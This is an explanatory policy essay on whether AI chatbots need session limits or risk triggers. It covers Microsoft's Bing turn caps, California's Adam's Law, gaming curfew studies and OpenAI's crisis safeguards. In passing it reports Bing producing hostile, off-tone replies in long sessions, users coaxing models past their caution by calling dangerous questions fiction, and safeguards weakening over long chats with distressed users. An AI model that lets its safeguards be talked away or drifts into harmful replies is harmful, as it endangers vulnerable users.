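# Should AI assistants have duty limits like those of fatigued professionals?

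## What a duty limit is and what it could mean for an AI assistant

A duty limit is a rule that a person or system must stop or pause work after a set amount of it. Doctors in training, airline pilots and truck drivers all have duty limits, because tired people make mistakes that can hurt others. Most AI assistants, programs such as ChatGPT that converse with users in ordinary language, have no such limit and will answer at any hour for as long as the user keeps writing. But lawmakers have begun to cap how long some people may talk to these systems, so whether an AI assistant should have something like a doctor's maximum shift is now a practical question.

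American hospitals limit the shifts of residents, who are doctors in specialist training. Under a typical policy, that of Bridgeport Hospital in Connecticut, residents stop scheduled clinical work after 24 continuous hours but may stay up to four more hours for teaching and for handing over patients. Nobody may assign them additional patient care in that time. The rules of MUSC (2024), the Medical University of South Carolina, likewise bar residents from admitting new patients after hour 24. A resident's main remaining task in hour 26 is therefore the handoff, which is the transfer of responsibility for a patient, task or conversation to another person or system.

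A chatbot might be in the fourth hour of a conversation with a distressed user whose messages have grown darker over the evening. In most places, no rule requires the company running the chatbot to stop at this point, pass the conversation to someone else or refuse new subjects. Whether there should be such a rule depends on what goes wrong with the doctor after many hours and whether anything similar goes wrong with the chatbot.

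### Why people decline over a shift

Sleep researchers explain alertness by two simultaneous processes. The pressure to sleep rises for as long as a person stays awake, while the circadian rhythm, a body clock with a period of nearly 24 hours, promotes wakefulness at some times of day and sleep at others. *Time-on-task decrement in vigilance is modulated by inter-individual vulnerability* sets out this model, and *Sleep-Wake Regulation and Its Impact on Working Memory Performance* applies it to sleepiness and mental performance, both of which get worse with hours awake and at night.

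Sleep pressure and the body clock do not rise and fall together. A resident who started at seven in the morning reaches hour 26 between eight and nine the next day. By then the body clock is promoting wakefulness again, but sleep pressure is at its highest of the shift. The body clock's night-time low has already passed, well within the permitted 24 hours. A limit on hours is therefore only a rough measure of how fatigued the doctor is.

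Attention can also decline over a long watch, even in someone who has slept well. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. The classic case is an operator at a radar-type display who starts to miss rare signals within the first half hour. *Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control* describes two families of explanation: the body's general arousal falls as the watch goes on, or the task uses up a limited stock of mental resources. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* notes that the decline does not always appear, and that it may be easier to see in a group than in an individual.

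Fatigue also tends to make performance uneven. A person who has gone without sleep can often still do a complex task well, but has more frequent lapses between stretches of good work. This is arguably one of the better reasons for counting hours, because a supervisor who looks in during a good stretch will see nothing wrong, and the resident may not notice anything either.

### How a language model handles a conversation

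A language model, the kind of program that underlies an AI assistant, has no sleep pressure or body clock. It computes each reply from its context, which is the text it reads before replying, including the conversation so far. A turn is one user message and the assistant's reply to it.

When a user sends a message, the application gives the model a context containing the operator's standing instructions, all earlier messages and replies, any documents or search results added so far, and the new message. The model processes all of this and produces a reply. The application adds the reply to the record and sends the whole record back to the model at the next turn. OpenAI's developer documentation describes each request to generate text as "independent and stateless". *Context Windows*, a guide for users of the AI service at the University of California, Santa Barbara, explains that the full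 history goes back to the model with every message. Engineers store some intermediate work to save time, but the reply still depends on the same text.

A model four hours into a conversation has not been working for four hours in the way a doctor four hours into a shift has. If the user leaves to make dinner and returns to the same context, the break has restored nothing, because there was nothing to restore. Hours are also a poor measure of how much the model has to deal with, since a four-hour conversation might hold thirty turns or three hundred.

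By hour four, the text the model reads is much longer than at the start, and the operator's instructions make up a smaller share of it. It includes hours of the user's distress and the assistant's own earlier replies, so a poor answer at turn 40 is part of what the model reads at turn 41. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, cautions in *Context windows* that more context is not automatically better, and OpenAI acknowledges in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that safeguards can become less reliable in long interactions.

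The text cannot grow indefinitely, because every model has a context window, a maximum amount of text it can take into account. Developers measure it in tokens of roughly four characters each. The models on UCSB's service have windows of 128,000 or 256,000 tokens, or about half a million or a million characters. As a conversation approaches the maximum, a chat application can drop the oldest text first, which Anthropic's *Understanding the context window* describes as "first in, first out". It can instead use compaction, which replaces a long context with a shorter summary so that work can continue. In the version that Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes, the model itself writes the summary of the older turns. Both methods can change the context abruptly in the middle of a conversation, so something the user confided at turn 10 may be reduced to half a line in a summary or lost entirely.

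A new conversation normally begins without the old one's text. Some systems keep a memory through what Anthropic calls structured note-taking, in which the model writes notes to storage outside the context and can read them in a later session. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a special case called safety summaries, which are short notes about earlier signs of serious risk that the company keeps for a limited time so that the model can take them into account in later conversations. Since only written text carries over, a model "recovers" when someone changes what it reads, not by sleeping as a tired doctor does.

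For both the doctor and the model, the important quantity is the hazard, which is the chance of a serious failure in the next turn or hour, given how long the session has already run. At turn 200, for instance, it is the probability of a serious failure at that turn among conversations that have had none in the first 199. The hazard differs from the total risk of a conversation, which grows with the number of turns even if the hazard stays constant. If the hazard were one in a thousand at every turn, a conversation of 20 turns would carry about a 2 per cent chance of at least one serious failure, and a conversation of 200 turns about 18 per cent. Splitting the long conversation into ten conversations of 20 turns would leave the overall chance at 18 per cent. A restart makes the service safer only if the hazard rises as the conversation goes on and falls again when the context is fresh.

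### Two purposes in one word

A medical resident's duty limit exists mainly to protect the quality of care. It also spares the resident, but the comparison with a chatbot depends on the limit's effect on the patient. The concern is that a tired resident gives worse care, not that the patient has had too much of it. A rested colleague can take over without a gap.

A parent who limits a child's screen time has a different worry. The parent thinks the child has watched enough and should now sleep, do homework or spend time with other people. That reason applies even though the tenth episode of a cartoon is as well made as the first, and it would still apply if the television were replaced with a new one.

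People who propose limits on chatbots often worry about both declining quality and overuse, but the two call for different rules. A limit meant to protect quality is most naturally measured in text, as turns or tokens, and should cover every user whose conversations run long, including a programmer who has spent all day on one piece of software. The operator can even renew the context in the background while the user carries on. A limit meant to prevent overuse is most naturally measured in time, added up across conversations so that users can't avoid it by opening a new one. There is a case for applying this limit only to people who are especially at risk, such as children. A better model would weaken the case for the quality limit but not for the overuse limit, and might strengthen the case for the overuse limit if people found the model harder to leave.

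California's Adam's Law of 2026 (text published by CalMatters, 2026) sets default time caps for users under 18 and separately lists "limits on multiturn conversations" among the technical controls that can keep child safety measures from degrading.

Both worries apply to the distressed user in the fourth hour of the conversation. The safeguards may be weaker than they were at the start, and the user, unlike the model, gets tired. Someone who began writing at ten in the evening is still awake between one and two in the morning, when sleep pressure is high and the body clock promotes sleep. The user's tiredness may be a good reason to end the conversation, even if the assistant's replies are flawless.

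### The possible measures

A fixed limit takes effect after a set number of turns, minutes or hours, whatever is happening at the time. A session cap is a fixed limit on one continuous conversation, and a daily cap is a fixed limit on total use in a day. A turn cap is a session cap that counts turns instead of time. The table lists it separately because counting turns serves a different purpose from counting time. A risk trigger takes effect when a measured sign of danger crosses a threshold, however much time has passed.

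| Measure | What it measures | What it does | Purpose it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn cap | Turns in one conversation | Ends the conversation at a set number | Mainly quality |
| Session cap | Time in one continuous conversation | Ends the conversation, or locks it for a while | Mainly protecting the user; quality only so far as time tracks the amount of text |
| Daily cap | Total time across a day's conversations | Blocks further use until the next day | Protecting the user |
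| Break reminder | Time since the session began | Suggests a pause, which the user may ignore | Protecting the user |
| Fresh restart | Nothing by itself; a cap, a trigger or the user sets it off | Begins a new context without the old text, or with a short summary of it | Quality |
| Risk trigger | Signs of danger in the user's messages or the assistant's replies | Sets off a warning, a restart, a pause or a handoff | Either, depending on the sign it looks for |
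| Handoff to a person | Nothing by itself; a cap, a trigger or the user sets it off | Gives a human responsibility for what happens next | Both |

Several of these are incomplete as rules, because a handoff needs a trigger and a risk trigger needs an action to follow it. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988* (2026), an analysis of a bill as it stood that April, describes a rule with both. Under the bill, a user's first credible statement of intent to harm themselves or others would make the chatbot show a warning and crisis line details. A second such statement within 72 hours would stop the chatbot from replying until a human moderator had reviewed the case. The 72-hour window does not limit how long a user who makes no such statement can keep talking.

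A fixed limit needs only a counter, whereas a risk trigger depends on a detector, which can miss real cases or flag harmless ones. Sensitivity is the share of real cases the detector catches, and specificity is the share of harmless cases it leaves alone. A hypothetical detector with 90 per cent sensitivity and 99 per cent specificity would miss 10 of every 100 conversations in which a user was in real danger and interrupt 10 of every 1,000 in which nothing was wrong. Lowering the threshold for action catches more real cases but also interrupts more harmless conversations.

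### The answers on offer

One option is to give AI assistants fixed limits, much as hospitals do with residents. Such a rule is easy to state and audit, and it works even when nobody has noticed a problem. But it stops harmless conversations as readily as dangerous ones, and it does nothing about dangers that arise in the first ten minutes.

Supporters of risk triggers would base intervention on what the user and the assistant have written rather than on how long the conversation has lasted, with a person taking over in serious cases. This spares most users any interruption, but it relies on detecting the risk in time and on someone being available to respond.

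It may also be that AI assistants should have no duty limit. On this view, the comparison with a doctor fails because the model does not get tired. Developers would be responsible for fixing any safeguards that weaken in long contexts, and adults would decide for themselves how long to talk to a machine. The argument is strongest when risk does not rise with the length of a conversation, and weaker when it does, because a user may encounter the defect before the developer fixes it.

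Professions with long experience of fatigue use both fixed limits and risk triggers. The ACGME (2020), the council that accredits American residency programmes, limits residents to 80 hours a week. It also expects residents and their teachers to recognise when a doctor is too fatigued to provide safe care and to hand the patient over, however many hours the doctor has worked. Aviation has a more formal version, the fatigue risk management system, which uses monitoring and data to control fatigue and supplements or replaces fixed hour limits. A chatbot might similarly have a generous session cap as a backstop, with triggers that act long before most conversations come near it.

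## The case for fixed limits on conversation length and daily use

Anyone with a clock can enforce a one-hour limit. Supporters of fixed limits accept that they are somewhat imprecise because most other ways of deciding when a conversation should stop depend on the judgement of the chatbot, the user or the company.

An inspector can check a one-hour limit from the times of the messages in each session, without reading what a child wrote or judging the child's state of mind. A duty to stop when a child seems distressed is much harder to check, because two careful readers may disagree about the same conversation.

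A time limit also still works when the model is failing. A model whose replies have deteriorated may not reliably detect the problem, and a separate detector can miss signs its designers did not expect. Maria Raine, whose teenage son Adam died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT, told California lawmakers that apparently "no alarm bells" inside the system had gone off, according to a hearing transcript from CalMatters. A time limit would not have detected the danger either. It could only have shortened the conversations, and nobody knows whether that would have been enough.

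Users can sometimes talk a model out of its caution, for example by saying that a dangerous question is for a story, but they can't persuade a timer in the surrounding application because it doesn't process what they write. If engineers instead instruct the model to stop after an hour, the limit is just more text in the context, and a persistent user may get round it.

Supporters also distrust the companies' motives. The Senate Commerce Committee's *CHATBOT Act* (2026), a summary of a federal bill, warns of rewards, nudges and notifications that keep children in conversations. In *A Victory for Children*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla, California assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan accuses technology companies of putting profit ahead of children's safety. A company that chooses its own risk threshold can set it high without many outsiders noticing, but it would have to persuade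 a legislature to raise a legal limit from one hour to two.

### Rules and standards

Legal scholars have long studied a similar choice between rules and standards. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), Louis Kaplow distinguished the two by when their content is settled. Lawmakers settle the content of a rule before anyone acts, as with a speed limit of 55 miles an hour. A ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard, because a court decides much of what counts as excessive after the driver has acted.

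A rule costs more to write than a standard, because somebody has to investigate the matter and pick a number. But it costs less to apply, because drivers don't have to guess what a court will think excessive and courts don't have to work it out each time. Suppose a rule costs R to write and r per case to apply, while a standard costs S and s. Over n cases, the rule is cheaper when R + nr < S + ns, or n > (R − S)/(s − r). If the rule cost $1 million more to write and saved $10 a case, it would pay for itself after 100,000 cases. Rules therefore suit conduct that is frequent and similar each time, while standards suit conduct that is rare or varied.

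Chatbot sessions are frequent, but they differ considerably, and a time limit applies equally to an hour of algebra help and an hour of talking with someone in despair. Lawmakers could write exceptions for conversations with people in despair, but each exception makes the rule harder to write and may bring back the judgement that the fixed limit was meant to replace.

With software, a fixed limit may also save little per case. Kaplow was concerned with people who must interpret the law and officials who must apply it, but an automated detector, once built, can assess one more conversation for very little money. The better argument for a numerical limit is that outsiders can check it, whereas deciding in court whether a company's detector was adequate would still be expensive.

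Business groups have made part of this argument, perhaps unintentionally. The California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), a letter opposing an early version of the state's chatbot bill, complained that companies could not tell what counts as "severe" emotional harm to a "reasonable child". It also pointed out that the bill did not define how often a "periodic" notice must appear. The letter called the default settings prescriptive too, but a setting of one hour is clear to companies in a way that these terms are not.

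### Microsoft's caps on Bing

Microsoft gave an early demonstration of a fixed limit in February 2023, when it previewed a chatbot in its Bing search engine. Chats initially had no length limit. About a week later, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* reported that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or users could provoke it into replies outside its intended tone. Fortune (2023) recounted an exchange in which the chatbot wrote that it felt "betrayed and angry" after a user turned out to be a journalist.

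Microsoft said that very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes picked up the tone of the person writing to it. Both explanations concern the text in the model's context rather than anything resembling fatigue.

On 17 February Microsoft capped Bing chats at 5 turns per session and 50 per day. After the fifth turn, Bing prompted the user to start a new topic and cleared the context. According to Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*, the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns, and only about 1 per cent of conversations had 50 or more messages. The session cap was a third of the 15 turns at which Microsoft had reported trouble.

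Five days later, Microsoft raised the limits to 6 turns per session and 60 per day, as it announced in *The new Bing and Edge – Increasing Limits on Chat Sessions*. It said that many users wanted longer chats back and that it had imposed the caps in response to "a handful of cases". The daily cap next rose to 100 on 24 February, according to Neowin's *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update* (2023). Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day* reports later increases to 10 and 120 and then to 15 and 150. By the end of March the limits were 20 and 200, according to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat's session limit* (2023). They reached 30 and 300 on 1 June, as Okemwa (2023) reported in *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*. The session cap had risen sixfold in fifteen weeks, to twice the length at which Microsoft had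 first described problems.

The cap was arguably a success, because it protected users from a fault Microsoft had not foreseen while engineers worked on the model. Microsoft conceded that its internal testing would not typically have found such long and intricate sessions. But its February posts give no failure rates at turn 5, 15 or 30, so outsiders could not tell how much the increases in the cap reflected a better model rather than customer complaints. That is a reason for someone outside the company to set the cap, or at least to see the data behind it.

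The session cap was meant to protect quality, since users could click an icon and continue with a fresh context. The daily cap is harder to explain. If the application cleared the context after every five turns, turn 51 of the day should have been no riskier than turn 1, and Microsoft gave no separate reason for stopping at 50 turns.

### From break reminders to Adam's Law

California began with break reminders under SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Tech.co's *Landmark California Bill Is First in Nation to Regulate AI Chatbots* (2025). The law covers companion chatbots, broadly defined as systems that give human-like replies, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many interactions. At least every three hours of continuing interaction, operators had to remind users they knew to be minors that the chatbot was not human and that they should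 take a break, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). China's rules for companion chatbots use a two-hour reminder.

Such a reminder is there to protect the user, both from overuse and from mistaking the chatbot for a person.

Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, went further on its own. In October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then, it would limit these chats to two hours a day and gradually lower the limit. The cap also served to protect users, but the company treated it as a step towards ending the chats rather than a lasting safeguard.

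Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, or Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. The law takes its name from Adam Raine. It passed the state Senate by 39 votes to 0 and the Assembly by 64 to 4. The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces, requires operators that admit children to companion chatbots to apply these default settings from 1 July 2027:

- A child may spend at most one hour in a "single continuous usage session".
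- A child may spend at most two hours a day with all the companion chatbots under one operator's control.
- Push notifications are off.
- Memory of earlier conversations is off, with some exceptions for users aged 16 and 17.

Only a parent or guardian can change these settings, through an account linked to the child's. The parent can lengthen or shorten the hours, and can block access altogether for a child under 16. If no parent has linked an account, the defaults stay in place, so a 17-year-old whose parents take no interest cannot get a longer session.

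Both time limits are mainly meant to protect the child. *Nation's Strongest Chatbot Protections for Children Advance in California Legislature* (2026), from the Office of Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, described the target of the bill and a companion measure as "the risk of prolonged chatbot interactions by children" when both were before committees in April. The one-hour limit may also keep some contexts short, but the law does not require the application to clear the text before the next session.

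The provision of Adam's Law most clearly about quality mentions multiturn conversations but sets no numerical limit. An operator may turn memory on by default for 16- and 17-year-olds only if it has effective controls to keep safeguards from weakening, and an operator that relied on a turn limit would choose the number itself. In Kaplow's terms, Adam's Law uses a rule to limit the child's time and a standard to keep the model's safeguards from degrading. The federal CHATBOT Act combines the two purposes. The Senate Commerce Committee justifies the act's time and memory limits as a way to prevent unhealthy interactions, saying that prolonged conversations increase the risk of "chatbot drift".

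Adam's Law also requires operators to assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, and to take reasonable steps to reduce them. Operators must refer children to crisis services and take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from encouraging self-harm, expressing romantic interest or discouraging breaks. Independent audits start by 2029, although operators with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A child who suffers actual harm because an operator ignored the time limits can also sue.

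The new law also deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors, including the three-hour reminder, and does not delay the deletion. Since most California laws take effect on the following 1 January, the state appears to require neither the old reminder nor the new caps from January to June 2027. After that, operators must provide usage reminders again, but they can choose the interval.

OpenAI supported the bill. O'Leary's *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety* (2026) lists tools for parents to limit their children's use among the requirements the company strongly supports, but does not list the default hours among them. OpenAI's letter to Newsom, *Senate Bill 1119 (Padilla, Wicks, Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), adds that its version of ChatGPT for teenagers already has Quiet Hours, Study Hours and break reminders. So we can infer little from the company's support about whether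 it would have chosen a one-hour limit.

### Objections to the limits

Adam's Law doesn't explain why the limit is one hour rather than 45 minutes or two hours, or why the same limit suits a seven-year-old and a seventeen-year-old. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, complains that the CHATBOT Act treats a high school senior like an elementary school pupil. Supporters can reply that every age limit and speed limit is somewhat arbitrary, and that a number can be useful without being the best possible one. This is a fair answer if the number is roughly right, but nobody has shown that it is for chatbots. Letting parents adjust the default reduces the harm from a badly chosen limit, but only for children whose parents adjust it.

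The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, makes the most direct attack on government time caps in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*. It calls them a "blunt mandate" that undermines parental authority, adds compliance costs and spreads age verification. It also expects First Amendment lawsuits claiming that the caps restrict access to speech. The objection about parental authority is stronger against an absolute cap than against a default that parents can change. Newsom's answer was that "parents can't compete" with companies' engineering and algorithms, as Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*. A default limit gives parents a starting point, so they do not have to argue for a limit every evening.

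Age checks are a drawback of age-based limits. Adam's Law directs operators to rely on age information that operating systems and app stores supply under another California law. An operator that does not determine ages must apply the children's protections to everyone, and may lift the default limits only for users it actually knows to be adults. Some adults would have to give up either some privacy or their longer conversations. A turn cap for all users, like Bing's, avoids this problem, which is one advantage of limiting text rather than time.

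A limit could also cut off someone in the middle of a crisis. In Reason's *Lawmakers Want To Shield Kids From AI Chatbots* (2025), Alex Ambrose, who also wrote ITIF's report, argues that encouraging beneficial uses of chatbots is as important as reducing harm. Adam's Law has no written exception to its time limits for a child who reveals suicidal thoughts just before the hour ends. But under separate duties that apply at any time, an operator that finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm must either notify a linked parent, where that would not endanger the child, or give the child a direct route to a crisis helpline. A sensible operator would keep that route open after the hour ends, but the law could have made this explicit. A chatbot rule could also reserve some minutes for connecting the user to a person, as hospitals reserve time for residents' handoffs.

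Children can also evade limits. ITIF notes that they can create extra accounts or borrow those of parents and friends. Opening a new chat is even easier, but it defeats only a limit meant to reduce the child's use, not one meant to keep the context short.

The wording of Adam's Law seems to have improved on this point. The Assembly committee's July analysis describes a one-hour limit on a "single conversation", which a child might have escaped by opening another. Lawmakers amended the bill twice in August, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026), and the final version refers to a continuous usage session. But it doesn't define how long a break must last before a new session can begin. The daily limit also applies to each company separately, so a child who has spent two hours with one operator's chatbot can spend another two with a competitor's, which may be less safe.

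### Do caps on use reduce use?

The closest evidence comes from computer games. In November 2019 China limited players under 18 to 90 minutes a day, or three hours on public holidays, and barred them from playing between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. In *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment*, Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023) used industry records of mobile play to compare heavy gaming in the 11 weeks before and after the rule, across about 2.4 billion player profiles. They defined heavy gaming as more than four hours a day on six days a week.

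After the rule, the share of profiles with heavy play in a given week rose from 0.77 to 0.88 per cent. The odds of heavy play rose by a factor of 1.14, well short of the doubling the researchers had decided in advance to treat as important. Average play per profile also rose, from 1.64 to 1.76 hours a week. Many other countries had similar or larger increases in heavy play over the same period, so the rule probably did not cause the rise. Slightly fewer new accounts appeared after the rule than before, so a surge of new accounts did not hide a fall in heavy play.

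China tightened the limits in September 2021, allowing minors one hour of play in the evening on Fridays, Saturdays, Sundays and public holidays. Over the next 11 weeks, heavy play rose again, from 0.44 to 0.59 per cent of profiles, and average weekly play from 1.29 to 1.51 hours.

This result gives good reason to doubt that the limits reduced heavy play overall, but much weaker reason to think that children ignored them, because the records cover players of all ages and the rule applied only to minors. Suppose that minors held a tenth of the profiles and were as likely as adults to play heavily. If every one of them had stopped playing heavily, the overall share of profiles with heavy play would have dropped only from 0.77 to about 0.69 per cent. Ordinary fluctuations could easily hide such a drop, as the odds ratio between single weeks before and after the rule ranged from 0.61 to 1.68.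 The number of profiles also exceeds China's population, so many people must have had more than one, and someone who divided a long evening among several might not have counted as a heavy player.

South Korea allows a better comparison between age groups, although it had a curfew rather than a cap on total time. From November 2011 it barred children aged 15 or under from online games between midnight and 6 a.m. *Effect of the Online Game Shutdown Policy on Internet Use* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2018) analysed national surveys from 2011 to 2015, with about 142,000 respondents in the affected age group and 102,000 aged 16 or above. It compared the change in each group's internet use, which removes trends common to both.

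The curfew appeared to reduce use by 3.6 minutes a day in 2012, 3.2 minutes in 2013 and 1.1 minutes in 2014. By 2015, the younger group's use had risen slightly relative to the older group's. The 2014 and 2015 differences were small enough to be due to chance. The researchers found no change in sleeping hours or internet addiction. The initial reduction was larger and lasted longer among girls, and among adolescents with low grades or little exercise, so the curfew may have been more useful for some children than the small average suggests.

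These figures have weaknesses too. The adolescents reported their own use, which people often misjudge, and the survey question covered the whole internet, so it would have shown no improvement if a child stopped playing games at midnight and watched videos instead. For a parent who wants the child asleep, though, that substitution would also be a failure of the policy. TechSpot's *Korea bans kids from late night gaming, they don't listen* reported within weeks of the curfew that young players were finding ways round it.

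A child can get around Adam's Law by borrowing an adult's account or moving to another company's chatbot when the two hours are up. The gaming studies therefore suggest modest reductions in total use at best. They are less relevant to whether an enforced pause helps a particular child late at night, and irrelevant to whether a turn cap keeps a model's replies safe.

South Korea ended its curfew on 1 January 2022 and left control of game time to a system based on parents' choices, according to Ungovr's *South Korea*. California combines the two approaches with a fixed limit that parents can change. The limit's effect will depend a good deal on how many parents link an account and which settings they choose, which cannot be predicted from either country's gaming data.

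## The case for risk triggers that bring in a person

A one-hour limit would stop a student partway through an evening of revision, but it would do nothing for someone who writes about suicide and leaves after ten minutes. Advocates of risk triggers would let the student continue and bring in a person to help the other user, because they think the danger depends on what is in the conversation and who the user is.

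More than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT, according to an estimate in NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) based on data OpenAI released in autumn 2025. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put the total number of weekly users at more than 900 million in February. If both figures held at once, about one user in 900 would raise the subject in a given week, and a rule for everyone would mostly affect users who didn't. A fixed limit would stop only people who talk for a long time, and distressed users may be more common among them, but most of the people it stopped would probably be in no danger.

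A session cap also does not alert anyone when something is wrong. *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports on Sophie Rottenberg, who died at 29 after confiding her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. A cap might have shortened those conversations, but it would not have alerted anyone who knew her. Mandatory reporting rules can oblige human therapists to tell someone else about a danger, but *How OpenAI's new ChatGPT parental controls work* (Axios, 2025) points out that those rules did not cover ChatGPT.

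In Willamette Week's *New Guardrails for AI Companions Could Be Coming to Oregon* (2026), Dwight Holton, who runs the crisis-line operator Lines for Life, said a chatbot bill that Oregon legislators were considering would turn a moment of crisis into "a moment of intervention, of hope". A person who writes about suicide to a chatbot has disclosed something that friends and doctors might never have heard. On this view, ending the conversation because an hour has passed would waste a chance to intervene.

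### How a risk trigger works

The clearest signal is an explicit statement, such as a user writing that they want to die. Other signals depend on earlier messages. A question about finding a new home for a dog is ordinary, but it may be a warning sign after an evening of messages about not wanting to live. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to interpret requests in light of earlier distress or harmful intent. A crisis statement repeated after the assistant has given a helpline number is also a signal, because the first response evidently did not resolve the crisis. A user can also ask for a human, which requires almost no interpretation.

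The assistant's own replies can also set off a trigger. OpenAI automatically blocks replies that its classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) identify as contrary to the model's safety training. Blocking a bad reply serves the same purpose as a turn cap, but it works at any point in a conversation.

Designers can score what they collect in several ways. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) mentions classifiers, blocklists of forbidden items, hash-matching (which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known harmful material) and reasoning models (which work through a problem in writing before they answer). A blocklist takes little computing but cannot distinguish a suicidal user from one writing an essay on *Hamlet*. A reasoning model can weigh the whole conversation but takes more computing. A designer might therefore run a quick classifier on every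 message and use the reasoning model only on those the classifier flags.

A trigger that scored each message in isolation could not detect that a user had made the same threat twice. Within one conversation, the earlier messages are normally in the context, but a trigger that works across conversations needs a stored record. The simplest record is a count, like the one over 72 hours that California's AB 1988 proposed. A written note can hold more, such as whether the user described a plan or a passing thought.

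The designer must then decide how high a score justifies action. Suppose the detector estimates a probability p that the user is in danger. Let L be the harm that intervening prevents if the user is in danger, and C the harm it does if they are not, perhaps by embarrassing them or teaching them to keep quiet. Intervening is better on average when pL > (1 − p)C, or p > C/(C + L). The system should therefore act when p exceeds 1 per cent if L is 99 times C, and when p exceeds 10 per cent if L is nine times C.

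Because C varies with the response, a sensible system has several thresholds. A gentler reply does the user almost no harm if the alarm is false, so weak evidence is enough to justify one. Texting the user's mother over a false alarm does much more harm. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) acknowledges that the company will sometimes alert parents when there is no real danger, and says it prefers this to staying silent. In effect, OpenAI judges L to be much larger than C even for a message to a parent, though it gives no numbers.

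Changing a classifier's threshold does not make its scores more accurate. In August 2025 OpenAI said that some harmful content had got through because a classifier underestimated its severity, and that it was adjusting the thresholds. Only a better classifier can separate such content from harmless messages with the same score.

Once a score crosses a threshold, the possible responses range from mild to drastic, and only some of them alert a human.

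| Response | What happens | Who else learns of the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Gentler reply | The model tries to calm the conversation and withholds harmful details | Nobody |
| Change of model | The application sends the conversation to a model that reasons for longer | Nobody |
| Crisis line | The assistant gives the user a number or a link | Counsellors, if the user contacts them |
| Staff review | Trained reviewers read the flagged conversation | The company |
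| Alert | The company sends a short message to a parent or chosen contact | Someone who knows the user |
| Emergency report | The company reports an imminent threat | Police or other emergency services |
| Live transfer | A counsellor takes over the conversation | The counsellor |

Switching models is the least familiar of these. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced in September 2025 that the company would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models. Its reason, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), was that the reasoning version of GPT-5 applied safety guidelines more consistently. The user keeps talking and may notice little difference.

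### OpenAI's system in 2026

OpenAI introduced alerts to parents in September 2025 and an equivalent for adult users, Trusted Contact, on 7 May 2026. A week later it announced safety summaries, which are notes that carry warning signs from earlier conversations into later ones.

Safety summaries address a weakness that OpenAI had already admitted. ChatGPT might correctly give a helpline number when a user first mentioned suicide but, many messages later, give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. A user could also express suicidal intent in one chat and ask a related question in another, where it looked harmless. To connect the two chats, a model trained for safety reasoning writes a short factual note about the earlier signs, which ChatGPT uses only when it is relevant to a serious safety concern. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised OpenAI on when to create a note, how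 much history to include and how long to take it into account. In the announcement, OpenAI says only that it keeps the notes for "a limited time".

The company tested the May updates, which included new training as well as the notes, on conversations it had designed to imitate high-risk situations. In single long conversations, safe responses improved by 50 per cent in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16 per cent in cases of harm to others. In tests across several conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, safe responses improved by 39 per cent and 52 per cent respectively.

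These results are encouraging, but OpenAI did not publish the starting rates. A 50 per cent improvement could mean that safe responses rose from 40 to 60 per cent of the test conversations, leaving the model failing in 40 of every 100, or from 64 to 96 per cent, leaving it failing in only 4. The test cases were also deliberately hard, so neither figure would give the failure rate among ordinary users.

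OpenAI also graded the notes themselves in more than 4,000 evaluations. They averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score is more worrying because a mistake in a note can affect every conversation in which ChatGPT uses it, and a few notes could be badly wrong despite a high average. In everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the notes. This supports the claim that triggers can leave harmless conversations alone, at least when they lead only to a more careful reply. By contrast, users soon asked for longer chats after Microsoft capped them on Bing.

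Trusted Contact goes further by bringing in someone outside OpenAI. An adult user names one other adult, who has a week to accept. If the automated monitoring then finds signs of a serious risk of suicide, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with the contact themselves. A small team of trained reviewers looks at the case. If they agree that the risk may be serious, the contact receives a brief email, text or app notification. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) says the company aims to complete these reviews in under an hour.

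The alert gives only the general reason for concern and includes none of the chat. According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, a conversation goes to the reviewers only after the user has seen the warning. This protects privacy considerably, but it also gives a user who regrets saying too much a chance to retract it or perhaps remove the contact.

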